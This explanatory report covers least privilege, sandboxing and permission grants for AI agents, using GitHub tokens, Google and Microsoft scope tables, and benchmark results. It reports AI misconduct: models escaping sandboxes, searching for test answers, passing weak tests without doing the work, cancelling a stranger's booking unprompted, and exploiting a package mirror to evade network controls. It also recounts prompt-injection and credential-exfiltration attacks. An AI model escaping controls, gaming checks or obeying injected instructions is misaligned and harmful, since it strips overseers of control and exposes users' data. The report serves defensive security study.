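# Which AI agent tasks require broad permissions, and what that means for containment

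## Permissions, sandboxes and dispositions

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by calling tools, running commands or operating software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the user states a task in ordinary language and the model calls one tool after another to complete it. In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The agent must search the mailbox, retrieve some messages and write to disk. Many tools now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a program called an MCP server offers operations on a service, and any compatible agent can discover and call them.

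Each of those steps needs access to something, and companies have been widening that access quickly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that a year earlier, the company's engineers would have refused outright to give its Claude models enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It divides the risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage, or blast radius, grows with every new thing the agent can access.

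### How authority reaches an agent

A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource, such as writing to a given code repository. A grant is a set of permissions, and a credential such as a password or token usually carries it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority more broadly, as every operation the agent can cause, whether directly or through a credential or tool server within its reach. The broader definition matters because a tool may hold a credential that allows more than the tool's description suggests.

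The simplest way to give an agent access is for the user to hand over one of their own credentials. On GitHub, where many programmers store and share code, this is a personal access token. The agent then acts as the user and can do whatever the user can do, except for anything the user excluded when creating the token.

The agent can also have its own identity. A GitHub App, for instance, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named repositories. In the older security literature, an agent with its own identity would count as a principal, the unit that a system grants access to and holds accountable, while an agent using its user's token would not.

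The loosest arrangement is a browser in which the user has already logged in. Nobody grants the agent specific permissions, and it can do whatever the session allows. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a rival of GitHub, saying that the work is done. The agent needs only to open that page and write in one comment box. But it works by clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot separate what the task needs from everything else the session allows.

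Anthropic has not decided whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit its user's permissions, and expects some blend of the two. Its desktop product Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the computer's keychain and gives the agent's virtual machine a weaker token for each session. The company can revoke that token without affecting the user's credentials.

### Least privilege and one GitHub token

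The standard advice on how much permission to grant is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder proposed it in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, where they said that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also wanted fewer programs to audit when someone suspected misuse.

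In one of their examples, an airline reservation clerk may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Both jobs are fixed, so the airline can write down the privileges for each one once, but a general-purpose agent's job changes with every request.

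Parkinson and colleagues give an example of how far practice can depart from the principle. A coding assistant connects to GitHub through GitHub's MCP server, using a "classic" personal access token with the "repo" scope. A scope is a bundle of permissions that the user accepts or declines as a whole. The assistant can now use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. The user asks it to summarise the open issues (bug reports and requests that people file against a project) in one repository. That takes two tools, one to list issues and one to read them, and neither writes anything.

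The design of the scope explains most of the gap. In GitHub's (2026) tool list for the server, listing issues requires the same "repo" scope as pushing files, deleting files and merging other people's changes. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, "repo" gives full access to public and private repositories, and also covers collaborators, webhooks (automatic notices to outside addresses) and some resources of the user's organisation, such as team memberships. There is no read-only version for private code, but deleting a whole repository requires a separate scope.

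The token also permits actions that no tool on GitHub's list performs, such as adding a collaborator to a repository. An assistant with a command line and read access to the file holding the token could make that change by contacting GitHub directly. Hiding tools does not reduce what the token permits. The server hides tools that a classic token lacks the scopes to use, a feature GitHub (2026) introduced in January, but the writing tools remain here because reading and writing share a scope. A read-only setting removes the writing tools but leaves every private repository readable.

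GitHub also offers a narrower "fine-grained" token. According to its *Managing your personal access tokens*, this token works for a single owner's resources, and the user can restrict it to specific repositories and permissions. GitHub recommends it wherever possible. But users cannot use it to contribute to public projects of which they are not members, or to work across several organisations at once, so a developer who sends fixes to other people's open-source projects may have to use a classic token. Excessive permissions also long predate agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged.

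### The confused deputy and prompt injection

Spare authority matters more because people other than its rightful holder can use it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given its compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

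The user had no right to alter the billing file, but the compiler did, for an unrelated purpose. Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the person running it, and had no way to specify which one applied to a particular write. He recommended capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. A user without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it.

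The GitHub assistant can fall into the same position. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an attacker could file a malicious issue in a public repository to make a user's agent leak data from private ones. The attack needed no bug in the server, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. The attacker had no access to the private repositories, but the agent did because it was working on the user's account.

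This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads material containing hidden instructions and may follow them as if its user had given them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a screening system to approve the candidate for interview. GitHub (2025) acknowledges that instructions can also be hidden on its platform, in places such as project descriptions, issues and comments.

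Unlike Hardy's compiler, which received a file name as a distinct input, a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the technology does not distinguish instructions from data and current defences try to add that distinction on top. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the centre's David C advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of hoping for a complete fix. He adds that if the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, it may be a poor use for a language model.

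Developers also can't simply train agents to ignore every instruction they come across, because some are useful. An agent summarising one issue may find that the issue depends on another and decide to read both, which the user would probably welcome. Tool manuals are also instructions from outside. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful adjustment from an attack by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but agents have little reliable information about where text came from. GitHub's server has a "lockdown" mode that uses one crude signal, whether the writer has permission to change the repository. When the mode is on, the tool for reading an issue returns an error if the writer lacks that permission. On a public project, this blocks many attackers but also ordinary people reporting bugs.

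Part of Hardy's remedy still works, because nobody can make an agent use authority it doesn't have. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a read-only token for the one repository would have prevented the GitHub attack.

### What an agent can reach, may do and chooses to do

The safety of the coding assistant depends on its sandbox, its permissions and its disposition. The sandbox limits which files, processes and network addresses it can access. Permissions determine what it may do with them. Disposition is what the model tends to do with the authority it has, including whether it stops when unsure. Containment covers the sandbox and permissions, because something other than the model enforces them.

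If the assistant runs in a sandbox that can contact only GitHub, the user's other files are safe and no data can go directly to an attacker's server. But the sandbox doesn't stop the assistant from publishing private code on GitHub, because the assistant needs access to GitHub to do its work. A narrower token would prevent this. With the classic token, the only safeguard is the model's refusal to follow the planted issue.

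That refusal is a different kind of protection. Anthropic's engineers say that training, system prompts and classifiers only shape what an agent tends to do, while the environment sets a hard limit on what it can do. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly argue that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the inputs and the context. If a model correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%. Sandboxes also fail, through bugs and bad configuration, but an engineer can inspect and test a sandbox's rules.

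A case from August 2026 shows why reach and permission need separate treatment. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes how a consumer agent running on Claude discovered that a gym's booking system did not check whose reservation a request would cancel, and then cancelled a stranger's reservation unprompted. The agent had legitimate access to the booking system and never left any sandbox, so no isolation boundary would have helped. CoSAI treats the incident as a failure of authorisation, which seems right because booking a class never requires the power to cancel other people's places. But the agent also chose to try the cancellation, and one with a different disposition might not have.

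Disposition is also distinct from competence. An assistant that misreads a branch name and overwrites a colleague's work may have meant only to help, while one that deletes a failing test to get a build to pass has understood the situation. More skill makes the first kind of mistake less likely but can make the second kind of behavior more likely. In Anthropic's experience, weaker models make more obvious errors, while stronger ones are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often past restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its staff have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test.

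### Where the harm comes from

Anthropic groups the dangers by source. A user may maliciously or carelessly direct the agent to do damage, for instance by having it run a destructive command the user does not understand. The model may take a harmful action that nobody requested. An outsider may use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model. Any of these could empty a repository through the assistant's classic token.

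The categories can overlap. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had submitted the attacker's prompt, defences that look for departures from the user's intent could not detect the attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits in the environment could have stopped it, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach. Such limits work the same way whether the threat comes from the user, the model or an outside attacker.

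All this is a reason to give an agent the smallest grant that still lets it finish its task, though defining that minimum takes some care. For the issue summary, the agent only needs to read one repository's issues, so there is little it can destroy. In the example from Parkinson and colleagues, the user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing code. The permission that lets it push a repair would also let it push a back door. A person who read each change closely enough could approve only the repairs, but no token can make that distinction. This raises the question of which tasks require access that includes the power to do serious harm.

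## What the minimum privilege for a task is

The right grant for the issue summary looks obvious. The principle of least privilege depends on every task having a single smallest grant that somebody can find. But some tasks have several minimal grants that differ greatly in what else they allow, and often nobody knows what an agent will need until it has started work.

### An exact definition

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) defines the minimum in terms of sets. A task T is the set of operations the agent has to perform. A grant F is a set of scopes or permissions, and A(F) is the set of operations that F authorises. The grant is sufficient if T ⊆ A(F), meaning that it authorises every operation in the task. One grant is smaller than another if the second authorises everything the first does and more. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant is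 smaller.

In the issue summary, the operations in T are listing the repository's issues and reading one. A read-only token for that repository is sufficient. The classic token is also sufficient, but it authorises far more, so it is not minimal.

Grants have to be compared by what they authorise, because their names can be misleading. For example, Google's advertising service has scopes called "adsense" and "adsense.readonly". The first authorises everything that the second does, but comparing only their names would not show this.

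The minimum privilege for a task can still be broad, because it depends on which permissions are on offer. If the repository is private and GitHub offers only classic tokens, the narrowest scope that lets an agent read its issues is "repo", which also lets the agent delete files. An agent can therefore comply fully with least privilege, as defined here, and still hold a lot of dangerous authority.

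The minimum privilege for a task also depends on how finely its operations are described. If "read an issue" counts as a single operation, a token for one repository looks identical to a token for fifty unless the description names the repository. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes each tool call by its operation, target and arguments, along with who delegated the work and in what session. That is closer to what a security engineer wants to control, but few services offer permissions that precise.

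### Several minimal grants for one task

A task can have more than one minimal set of permissions. A hotel might have one key that opens every room on the third floor and another that opens every suite. A cleaner who has to get into a third-floor suite could use either. Each key opens rooms that the other doesn't, so if the hotel has no narrower key that works, both are minimal. Mathematicians call a collection of sets like this, in which none contains another, an antichain. The hotel could create a single smallest key by cutting one for third-floor suites alone, and a software vendor could likewise add a permission that covers only the overlap.

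To find out how often this happens with real permissions, Xu used Google's and Microsoft's published tables of which permissions authorise which operations. Google's tables cover 23,852 methods, or individual operations, across 517 APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service. Of the methods that require a scope, 46% accept any one of several, and one method accepts any of 73. Microsoft's table covers Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 and related services, and links 919 permissions to endpoints, the addresses where programs perform operations. A program can use Graph on behalf of a work user, on behalf of a personal user or in its own right, and Xu treated these three modes separately.

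Xu then built tasks from the structure of the tables. Each Google task contained all the methods for one kind of resource, if there were 2 to 25 of them, and each Graph task contained 2 to 12 endpoints whose addresses began the same way. Xu also drew random sets of Google methods as a check. A script found every minimal sufficient grant for each task without using an AI model.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Share with no unique minimum |
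|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a work user | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting in its own right | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft Graph, acting for a personal user | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of 2, 3 or 5 methods | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

Nearly a third of the Graph tasks had no single right answer, compared with about one in thirty of the Google tasks. Xu attributes the difference to Google's finer-grained scopes. The personal-user row is based on only 24 tasks, so it means little by itself.

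These rates describe the permission tables. Xu generated the tasks and did not observe any agent at work, so the rates don't show how often a deployed agent meets the problem. An agent that handles email and calendars might meet it more or less often than one that manages user accounts. The rates also depend on the source of the tables. In a third collection, covering 1,263 other APIs, Xu found no tied tasks, mostly because those specifications record how a program proves its identity but not what it may then do.

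### Choosing between minimal grants

When two grants tie, someone still has to pick one, and the choice can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent has to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's service for storing and querying large datasets. Xu found two minimal grants for the task:

| Scope | Methods authorised | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
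| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

A company that mainly fears a leak would probably choose the "bigquery" scope, because a hijacked agent could look into fewer services, while one that fears damaged data would choose the read-only scope. (The read-only scope includes some methods that Xu counted as making changes, possibly because Xu classified methods mostly by the type of web request they use.) The definition doesn't rank leaks against damaged data, so it doesn't settle which scope to choose.

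Such conflicts are fairly common. Xu scored the tied grants on four measures: how many operations they authorise, how many of those change something, how many services they reach and whether they reach administrative functions. For 28.7% of the tied pairs on Google, at least two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders. On Graph the figure was 23.4% for programs acting for a work user and 15.7% for those acting on their own behalf.

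Many security tools avoid the problem by giving each permission a single privilege level. Microsoft rates nearly every Graph permission from 1 to 4. For the task of listing and creating OAuth2 permission grants, the records that let an application use someone's data, Xu found two minimal permissions. Microsoft puts both at level 4, although one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. In the two main modes, 67.4% and 74.4% of tied pairs had the same level. Much of this is because the scale has only four levels, since 61% of pairs in which one grant was smaller also had the same level.

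There is also a case for rating those two permissions equally, because even the narrower one lets an agent create permission grants, and so give an application new access. Counting the operations a permission allows is a useful check on its blast radius, but it gives creating a grant the same weight as reading a name from a directory. It can't replace asking what the worst of those operations would do.

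Xu also showed six frontier models Graph tasks, each with an unlabelled list of sufficient grants, some minimal and some larger, and asked them to choose the grant that gave the least additional authority. The models picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but picked the one with the fewest operations in only 74.1%. In 22.1%, another option was at least as good as the chosen grant on all four measures and better on at least one. A minimal grant can be worse than another option because "minimal" means only that no other sufficient grant fits entirely inside it, however many operations it includes.

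These models would thus have scored almost full marks on a benchmark that checked only for minimality. When they chose among minimal grants by name alone, they took the narrowest 54.6% of the time, compared with 79.9% when Xu told them how many operations each grant authorised. A deployed agent's task is harder because it must write its own request, and it may ask for too little or name a scope that does not exist. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves a grant, which seems sensible because the choice depends on which risks that person is willing to accept.

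### When nobody knows the task in advance

So far T has been a known list. Given such a list and a table of permissions, a computer can find every minimal grant, so the hard part is usually getting the list.

No method can find the minimum privilege for every program. Xu cites Schneider's *Least Privilege and More* (2003) as a formal argument for this. For example, a script might run a long calculation and delete a file only if the calculation finishes. Whether it needs permission to delete depends on whether the calculation ever ends, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program. Engineers can still work out the minimum for many particular programs.

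With agents, the same instruction can also lead to different operations. One agent might repair a failing build by editing the code and another by changing a configuration file. Each route has its own T and its own minimal grants. This creates ties separate from those Xu measured, which arise even when the task and route are both fixed.

An agent also finds out what it needs as it works. *Lingering Authority* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that has to carry a timeout setting from a file that defines an interface into one that handles serialisation (converting data for storage or transmission). At first the agent needs only the interface file, its test and the command that runs the test. Later it needs the serialisation file, but only until that part is finished. A nearby file of packaging notes might look relevant, but the agent never needs it for the task.

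A fixed list of permitted files would have to include the serialisation file throughout the run. That list would be minimal for the run as a whole but too broad for most of it. Least privilege can therefore apply to a whole task or to each moment within it, which is stricter. Parkinson and colleagues likewise argue that a single set of permissions large enough for all of a general-purpose agent's work will often exceed what any one task requires.

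An agent needs permissions to search for information as well as to use it. To find the file that contains a bug, an agent has to read several others. In hindsight it needed only one file, but someone setting permissions beforehand would have had to let it read many. The gap between the minimum known in hindsight and the minimum that can be set beforehand is widest for investigative work, and it consists mostly of read permissions.

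An agent that requests access step by step could end up with more authority than it would have needed if someone had planned the whole job. The Model Context Protocol recommends this approach, so Xu tested it on 23,448 invented workflows of two to eight methods, each within a single Google API. A program that took the narrowest minimal grant at every step ended up with the minimum for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. One that always took the widest minimal grant exceeded that minimum in only 5.5% of workflows. This suggests that the choice of grant at each step matters more than the accumulation of grants, though the result may not hold outside Google's APIs, where scopes may nest less neatly.

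*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) scores each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of risk, rather than listing operations. The risks are changing state, executing code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, having broad effects and leaving lasting changes. The paper takes the agent's highest score for each risk over a whole run and compares these with an "envelope" of scores that reviewers consider sufficient for the task. If the task is to read a bug report and suggest a patch, writing to a file exceeds the envelope. If the task is to copy information from one service into another's database, the envelope allows both writing and external access.

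This allows different routes to the same result, but someone has to set the envelope by judgement, and two quite different operations may get the same score. It also measures the authority that an agent used or tried to use, whereas A(F) covers everything the agent could have done.

### Can models predict what they will need?

*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether an agent that chooses its own route through a task can also say what access that route requires. It uses a benchmark called AuthBench. (*AuthBench* (2026) is also the name of an unrelated multilingual benchmark for identifying a text's author.) A model receives an instruction and a terminal environment, and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each of the 120 realistic tasks,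 and automatic checks test whether the task can be completed under the model's policy and whether an attack can succeed.

Frontier models left out permissions that the work required and granted others that it never used or that exposed sensitive files, often making both mistakes together. For example, running a script also requires access to the interpreter that executes it and any libraries it loads, which a model could miss because the instruction doesn't mention them.

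This combination rules out the simplest remedy, which is to tell the model to grant fewer permissions. That could work if models only granted too many. But a model that already omits permissions it needs would then fail more tasks, and it might still keep a sensitive permission it should have dropped.

Letting models reason for longer did not fix the problem either. Each model failed more consistently in its own way. Some wrote broad policies that left the system exposed, and others wrote tight policies that broke the task. Yan and colleagues think the difficulty comes from asking for the whole policy at once, because the model has to find everything the task needs and reject everything else in a single answer. They had models first simulate the task and list whatever it might touch, then check whether the task needed each entry. For models that tended to be too strict, this raised success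 on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8%, and it made attacks less successful for every model tested.

That result supports using a model to draft a grant and something else to check it. The check needs to test deliberately for excessive permissions, because they cause no trouble until somebody misuses them, whereas missing permissions usually become obvious when the work fails.

### Testing by taking permissions away

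One such test is to remove a permission and see whether the agent can still do the job. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to find malicious instructions in the rule files that coding agents read when they start work on a project. These files normally explain how to build and test the code, but an attacker can add instructions to them.

In Aletheia's running example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function from calculateTotal to calculate_total. The rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside computer first. A language model translates the upload request into three permissions: to read the archive, to run the transfer program and to connect to the outside computer. Aletheia runs the task in a sandbox once with all three permissions, then three more times, each with a different permission removed. Every run starts from the same copy of the project,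 and the agent always sees the same rule file, including the upload instruction. Afterwards, tests check that the new name works, the old name is gone and the function still calculates correctly.

Let C be the full configuration and C−p the same configuration without permission p. Aletheia labels p unnecessary for the task when three conditions hold:

- the work done under C passes the tests;
- the work done under C−p passes the same tests;
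- A(C−p) ⊊ A(C), so that removing p really did take something away.

The last condition is needed because permissions can overlap. If the agent also has permission to read the folder that contains the archive, it can still read the archive after its permission for the archive itself is removed. A successful run would not show that the agent could do the task without the archive.

The tests have to come from someone other than the author of the rule file. Otherwise an attacker could define the upload as part of the task. The tests also have to cover everything the developer wants, because an agent may pass an incomplete test without a permission that the real job requires.

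Testing the removal of each permission separately does not establish the minimum set. Suppose an agent has two editing tools, either of which could rename the function. It can do without either one, but not both. Shi and colleagues therefore claim only to find permissions that are individually unnecessary. A tester could go further by removing permissions one after another, restoring a permission only if the agent fails the task without it. If the agent performed reliably, this would end at a minimal set, but which editing tool remained would depend on which one the tester tried removing first.

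A successful run without a permission is better evidence than a failed one. Success shows that the task can be done without the permission, while failure may only mean that the agent chose a poor plan or ran out of time.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on 314 malicious rule files and 85 benign ones. It flagged all the malicious files and three of the benign ones. Checking a benign file took about 44 seconds and cost about 22 cents on average. But every run used the same model, GPT-5.5, and the same small task, renaming a function, which needs so little access that almost any additional request is unnecessary. The experiment shows that removal can expose requests unrelated to the work. It didn't test how well removal would sort out the permissions for a database migration, where many sensitive requests are legitimate and each test run could be slow and expensive.

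*Permission Denied* (2026) tests a whole set of restrictions at once. It takes an existing coding benchmark and adds limits on network access, files and system privileges, each of which can be open, restricted or locked. Comparing the results with an unrestricted run shows how much a policy reduces success and how much extra effort it causes. Administrators often need to know whether a given sandbox is good enough for a kind of work, and this comparison answers that, but it does not identify which permission was missing.

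### Permissions granted, used and needed

Most organisations run neither kind of experiment. They look at logs, which record what an identity (a person's or program's account) did with its permissions. They therefore know which permissions they granted and which the identity used. Least privilege means granting only the permissions needed, and logs don't show which those are.

An agent may use permissions that its task doesn't require. If the agent in the renaming example obeys the rule file and uploads the archive, the log will record three such permissions in use. An agent may also use a powerful tool when a weaker one would have been enough. Other permissions are necessary but rarely used. For example, an operator may go all year without restoring a database from a backup and then have to do it urgently.

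Identities across Microsoft's customers' clouds were using only 1% of the permissions they held, according to a March 2023 company blog post (Microsoft, 2023). This figure, the best known on unused permissions, comes from Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, which counted more than 40,000 permissions that an organisation could grant, over half of them high-risk. An administrator who held all 40,000 and used 400 would be at 1%, so the figure partly reflects how many permissions a full-access account includes. According to the blog post, more than half of identities were administrators or software workloads with every permission.

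Other editions also found low use. In Microsoft's *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2021), more than 90% of identities used less than 5% of their permissions. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* (2024) covers 209 million identities and reports that 2% of 51,000 permissions were used. Microsoft sells software that finds and manages excess permissions, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. But even if the true share of permissions used were ten times higher, most permissions in these clouds would still be unused.

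*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) studied 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8% of workflows were over-privileged, with write as well as read access to their repository. Microsoft's figure is a share of permissions rather than of workflows, so the two do not contradict each other and should not be averaged. Both describe the accounts and automation that companies had before agents came into wide use, so neither measures how much authority agents hold.

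## Coding and analysis inside a sandbox

Some useful agent work needs very little access. An agent can change the code in one repository, analyse files that a user supplies or research a question on the web, all from a temporary machine that holds nothing else of value. A person can usually look at the result before it affects anything. Current products suggest roughly this minimum for each kind of work:

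| | Code in one repository | Supplied files | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | The repository, its libraries and build tools | Copies of the supplied files | None of the user's |
| Files written | A working copy of the repository | Results in a temporary folder | Notes and a report |
| Processes | Shell, compiler and tests | Shell and Python | A program that fetches pages |
| Network addresses | Library sources during setup, then the code host | None | Public websites, for reading only |
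| Credentials | Permission to push to one branch | None | None |

### Code in one repository

GitHub's coding agent comes close to the first column. According to GitHub's *Application card* for its Copilot agents, the cloud agent works in a temporary environment that disappears after the session. It can access only the repository it is changing and can push only to one branch, a separate line of changes. It can't push directly to the default branch, which holds the project's main version. It also doesn't receive the keys and passwords that the organisation stores for its automated workflows, unless someone adds them to the agent's environment.

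A coding agent needs the network mostly to download libraries, and this can happen before it starts. In the cloud version of Codex, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, setup scripts first use the network and any secrets to install what the project needs. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user has turned on internet access. This suits a project whose needs are known at the start, but an agent that later needs another library can't download it. GitHub instead leaves its agent's network partly open, with a firewall that allows connections to GitHub's own hosts and, by default, to a list of sites that supply libraries.

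The agent must also deliver its changes, but it doesn't need to hold a credential. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub credentials on its own servers, and a proxy attaches them to requests after they leave the agent's virtual machine. A hijacked agent therefore can't steal the credentials, but it can still use them through the proxy, so containment also depends on which requests the proxy allows. The proxy blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything except a branch. The repository's rules determine which branches the agent may update, and if the user's account can bypass those rules, so can the agent.

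The work then arrives as a pull request, a proposal to merge one branch into another, which shows reviewers the changed lines. If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who gave Copilot the task, so someone else must approve the work. Automated workflows also need a person's permission to run. Otherwise, they could run the agent's code before anyone had read it.

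An agent can still affect outside systems before its code is merged. Claude Code has a feature that uses the user's GitHub account to reply to reviewers' comments. In some repositories a comment can start a deployment, and Anthropic suggests that users consider turning the feature off there.

Most coding work can wait for inspection in this way. In *Who Grades the Agent?*, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026) built a system that copies the files an agent has changed into a fresh environment and tests them there. It could handle 112 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long engineering jobs in repositories, and 68 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench, a more varied set of command-line jobs. The exceptions in Terminal-Bench included five tasks that needed special privileges or system directories and three whose product was a running process, which can't be judged from a set of files.

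Inspection can still miss bad work. Houlamy and colleagues also told an agent to pass the tests without doing the tasks, and it succeeded on 34 of the 180 tasks because the benchmark's tests were too weak. In one case, the agent was supposed to fix a crash but instead made the program exit before it reached the faulty code. Someone who read the changed lines carefully would probably have noticed.

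### Supplied files and the disposable container

File analysis needs even fewer permissions than coding. With Anthropic's code execution tool, the user uploads the data, and Claude analyses it in a container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. The container has no internet access and only preinstalled libraries. The agent can damage the uploaded copies or get the analysis wrong, but the original files are safe and the user can check the results before using them.

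Anthropic's chat product, claude.ai, runs code in a similar disposable container, which can call outside services but keeps files only for the session. Anthropic describes the blast radius as minimal but acknowledges that the design limits what Claude can do, because Claude has no lasting workspace and can't access files on the user's computer. A user who wants a spreadsheet updated every week has to upload it each time and then download the new version.

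Coding in a repository avoids much of this inconvenience because pushed work stays in the repository. Anthropic reclaims a cloud session's machine after a period of inactivity, but any branch the agent has pushed remains on GitHub. However, a session normally starts from the code on GitHub, so it lacks changes that exist only on the user's laptop, and commands still running when the machine is reclaimed are lost. Claude Code can also run on the user's own computer, with a sandbox that reduces how often it has to ask for approval.

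Even a sandbox with almost no network access usually needs a connection to the model itself. Claude Cowork could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's API. An outsider reported an attack that used this connection. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy that filtered network traffic allowed the upload because it checked only the destination. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to reject requests that lack the session's own token.

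The company now treats approving an address as permitting everything the service at that address can do. By that standard, many lists of approved sites permit a lot. The preset list for downloading libraries in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes github.com, google.com and azure.com. These sites do many things besides supply libraries, and some let anyone with an account store data.

Agents can misuse even a service that only supplies software packages. Houlamy and colleagues write that agents in OpenAI's internal security tests had access to Artifactory, a package mirror. They used its shared credentials to leave messages for one another, and agents later exploited flaws in it to get past the network controls.

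### Web research

A short list of allowed sites doesn't work for web research, because the agent doesn't know beforehand which sites will have the answer. The closest thing to a minimal permission is a Codex setting that allows any site but restricts the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests. These normally retrieve information without changing anything, whereas a POST request can submit a form or upload a file.

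OpenAI gives the example of a bug report that asks the agent to run a script, which sends the latest commit message to an attacker's server. A setting that allows GET requests but not POST would block this script because it uses POST. But an agent could put the same text in a URL and send it to the server with a GET request. Restricting the type of request therefore protects websites from the agent better than it protects the user's data.

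A research agent is safer with no private files or credentials. A malicious page could still distort its report, but could steal only what the user had put into the question. The user can check the report's sources before relying on it. The agent's web requests are harder to inspect, because websites receive them while the agent is still working.

Search tools that run on the model provider's computers need separate attention. Houlamy and colleagues point out that traffic from these tools never passes through the sandbox, so the sandbox's network limits don't apply to it.

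### What the restrictions cost

In August 2026, *Permission Denied* measured this cost with a tool called Boundary-Bench. The study tested twelve models, each paired with a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. Each pair attempted all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks three times under each of three policies:

- **Open:** the agent runs as root, the Linux administrator account, with unrestricted network access and files it can change freely.
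- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, and the network stays open.
- **Strictest:** the agent is an ordinary user with no way to gain further privileges. It can write only to its workspace and some temporary and cache folders, and can contact only a fixed list of 205 domains and its model provider.

The operating system enforced the limits, and agents learned of a restriction only when a command failed with an ordinary error message. The table gives the percentage of trials each model passed and how much its average cost per task rose from the open policy to the strictest one.

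| Model | Open | Non-root | Strictest | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9 | 72.3 | 74.2 | 29.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0 | 73.0 | 74.9 | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0 | 65.2 | 63.3 | 23.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5 | 68.2 | 65.2 | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 33.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4 | 60.3 | 55.1 | 21.4% |
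| GLM-5.2 | 73.4 | 59.6 | 55.8 | 30.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6 | 46.8 | 44.2 | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9 | 45.3 | 40.4 | 34.4% |

Every pair did worse and cost more under the strictest policy. Success rates fell by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest loss, to 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. Costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%, with by far the largest increase for Grok 4.5. Four models scored slightly higher under the strictest policy than under the looser non-root one, but such small differences mean little with only three trials per task.

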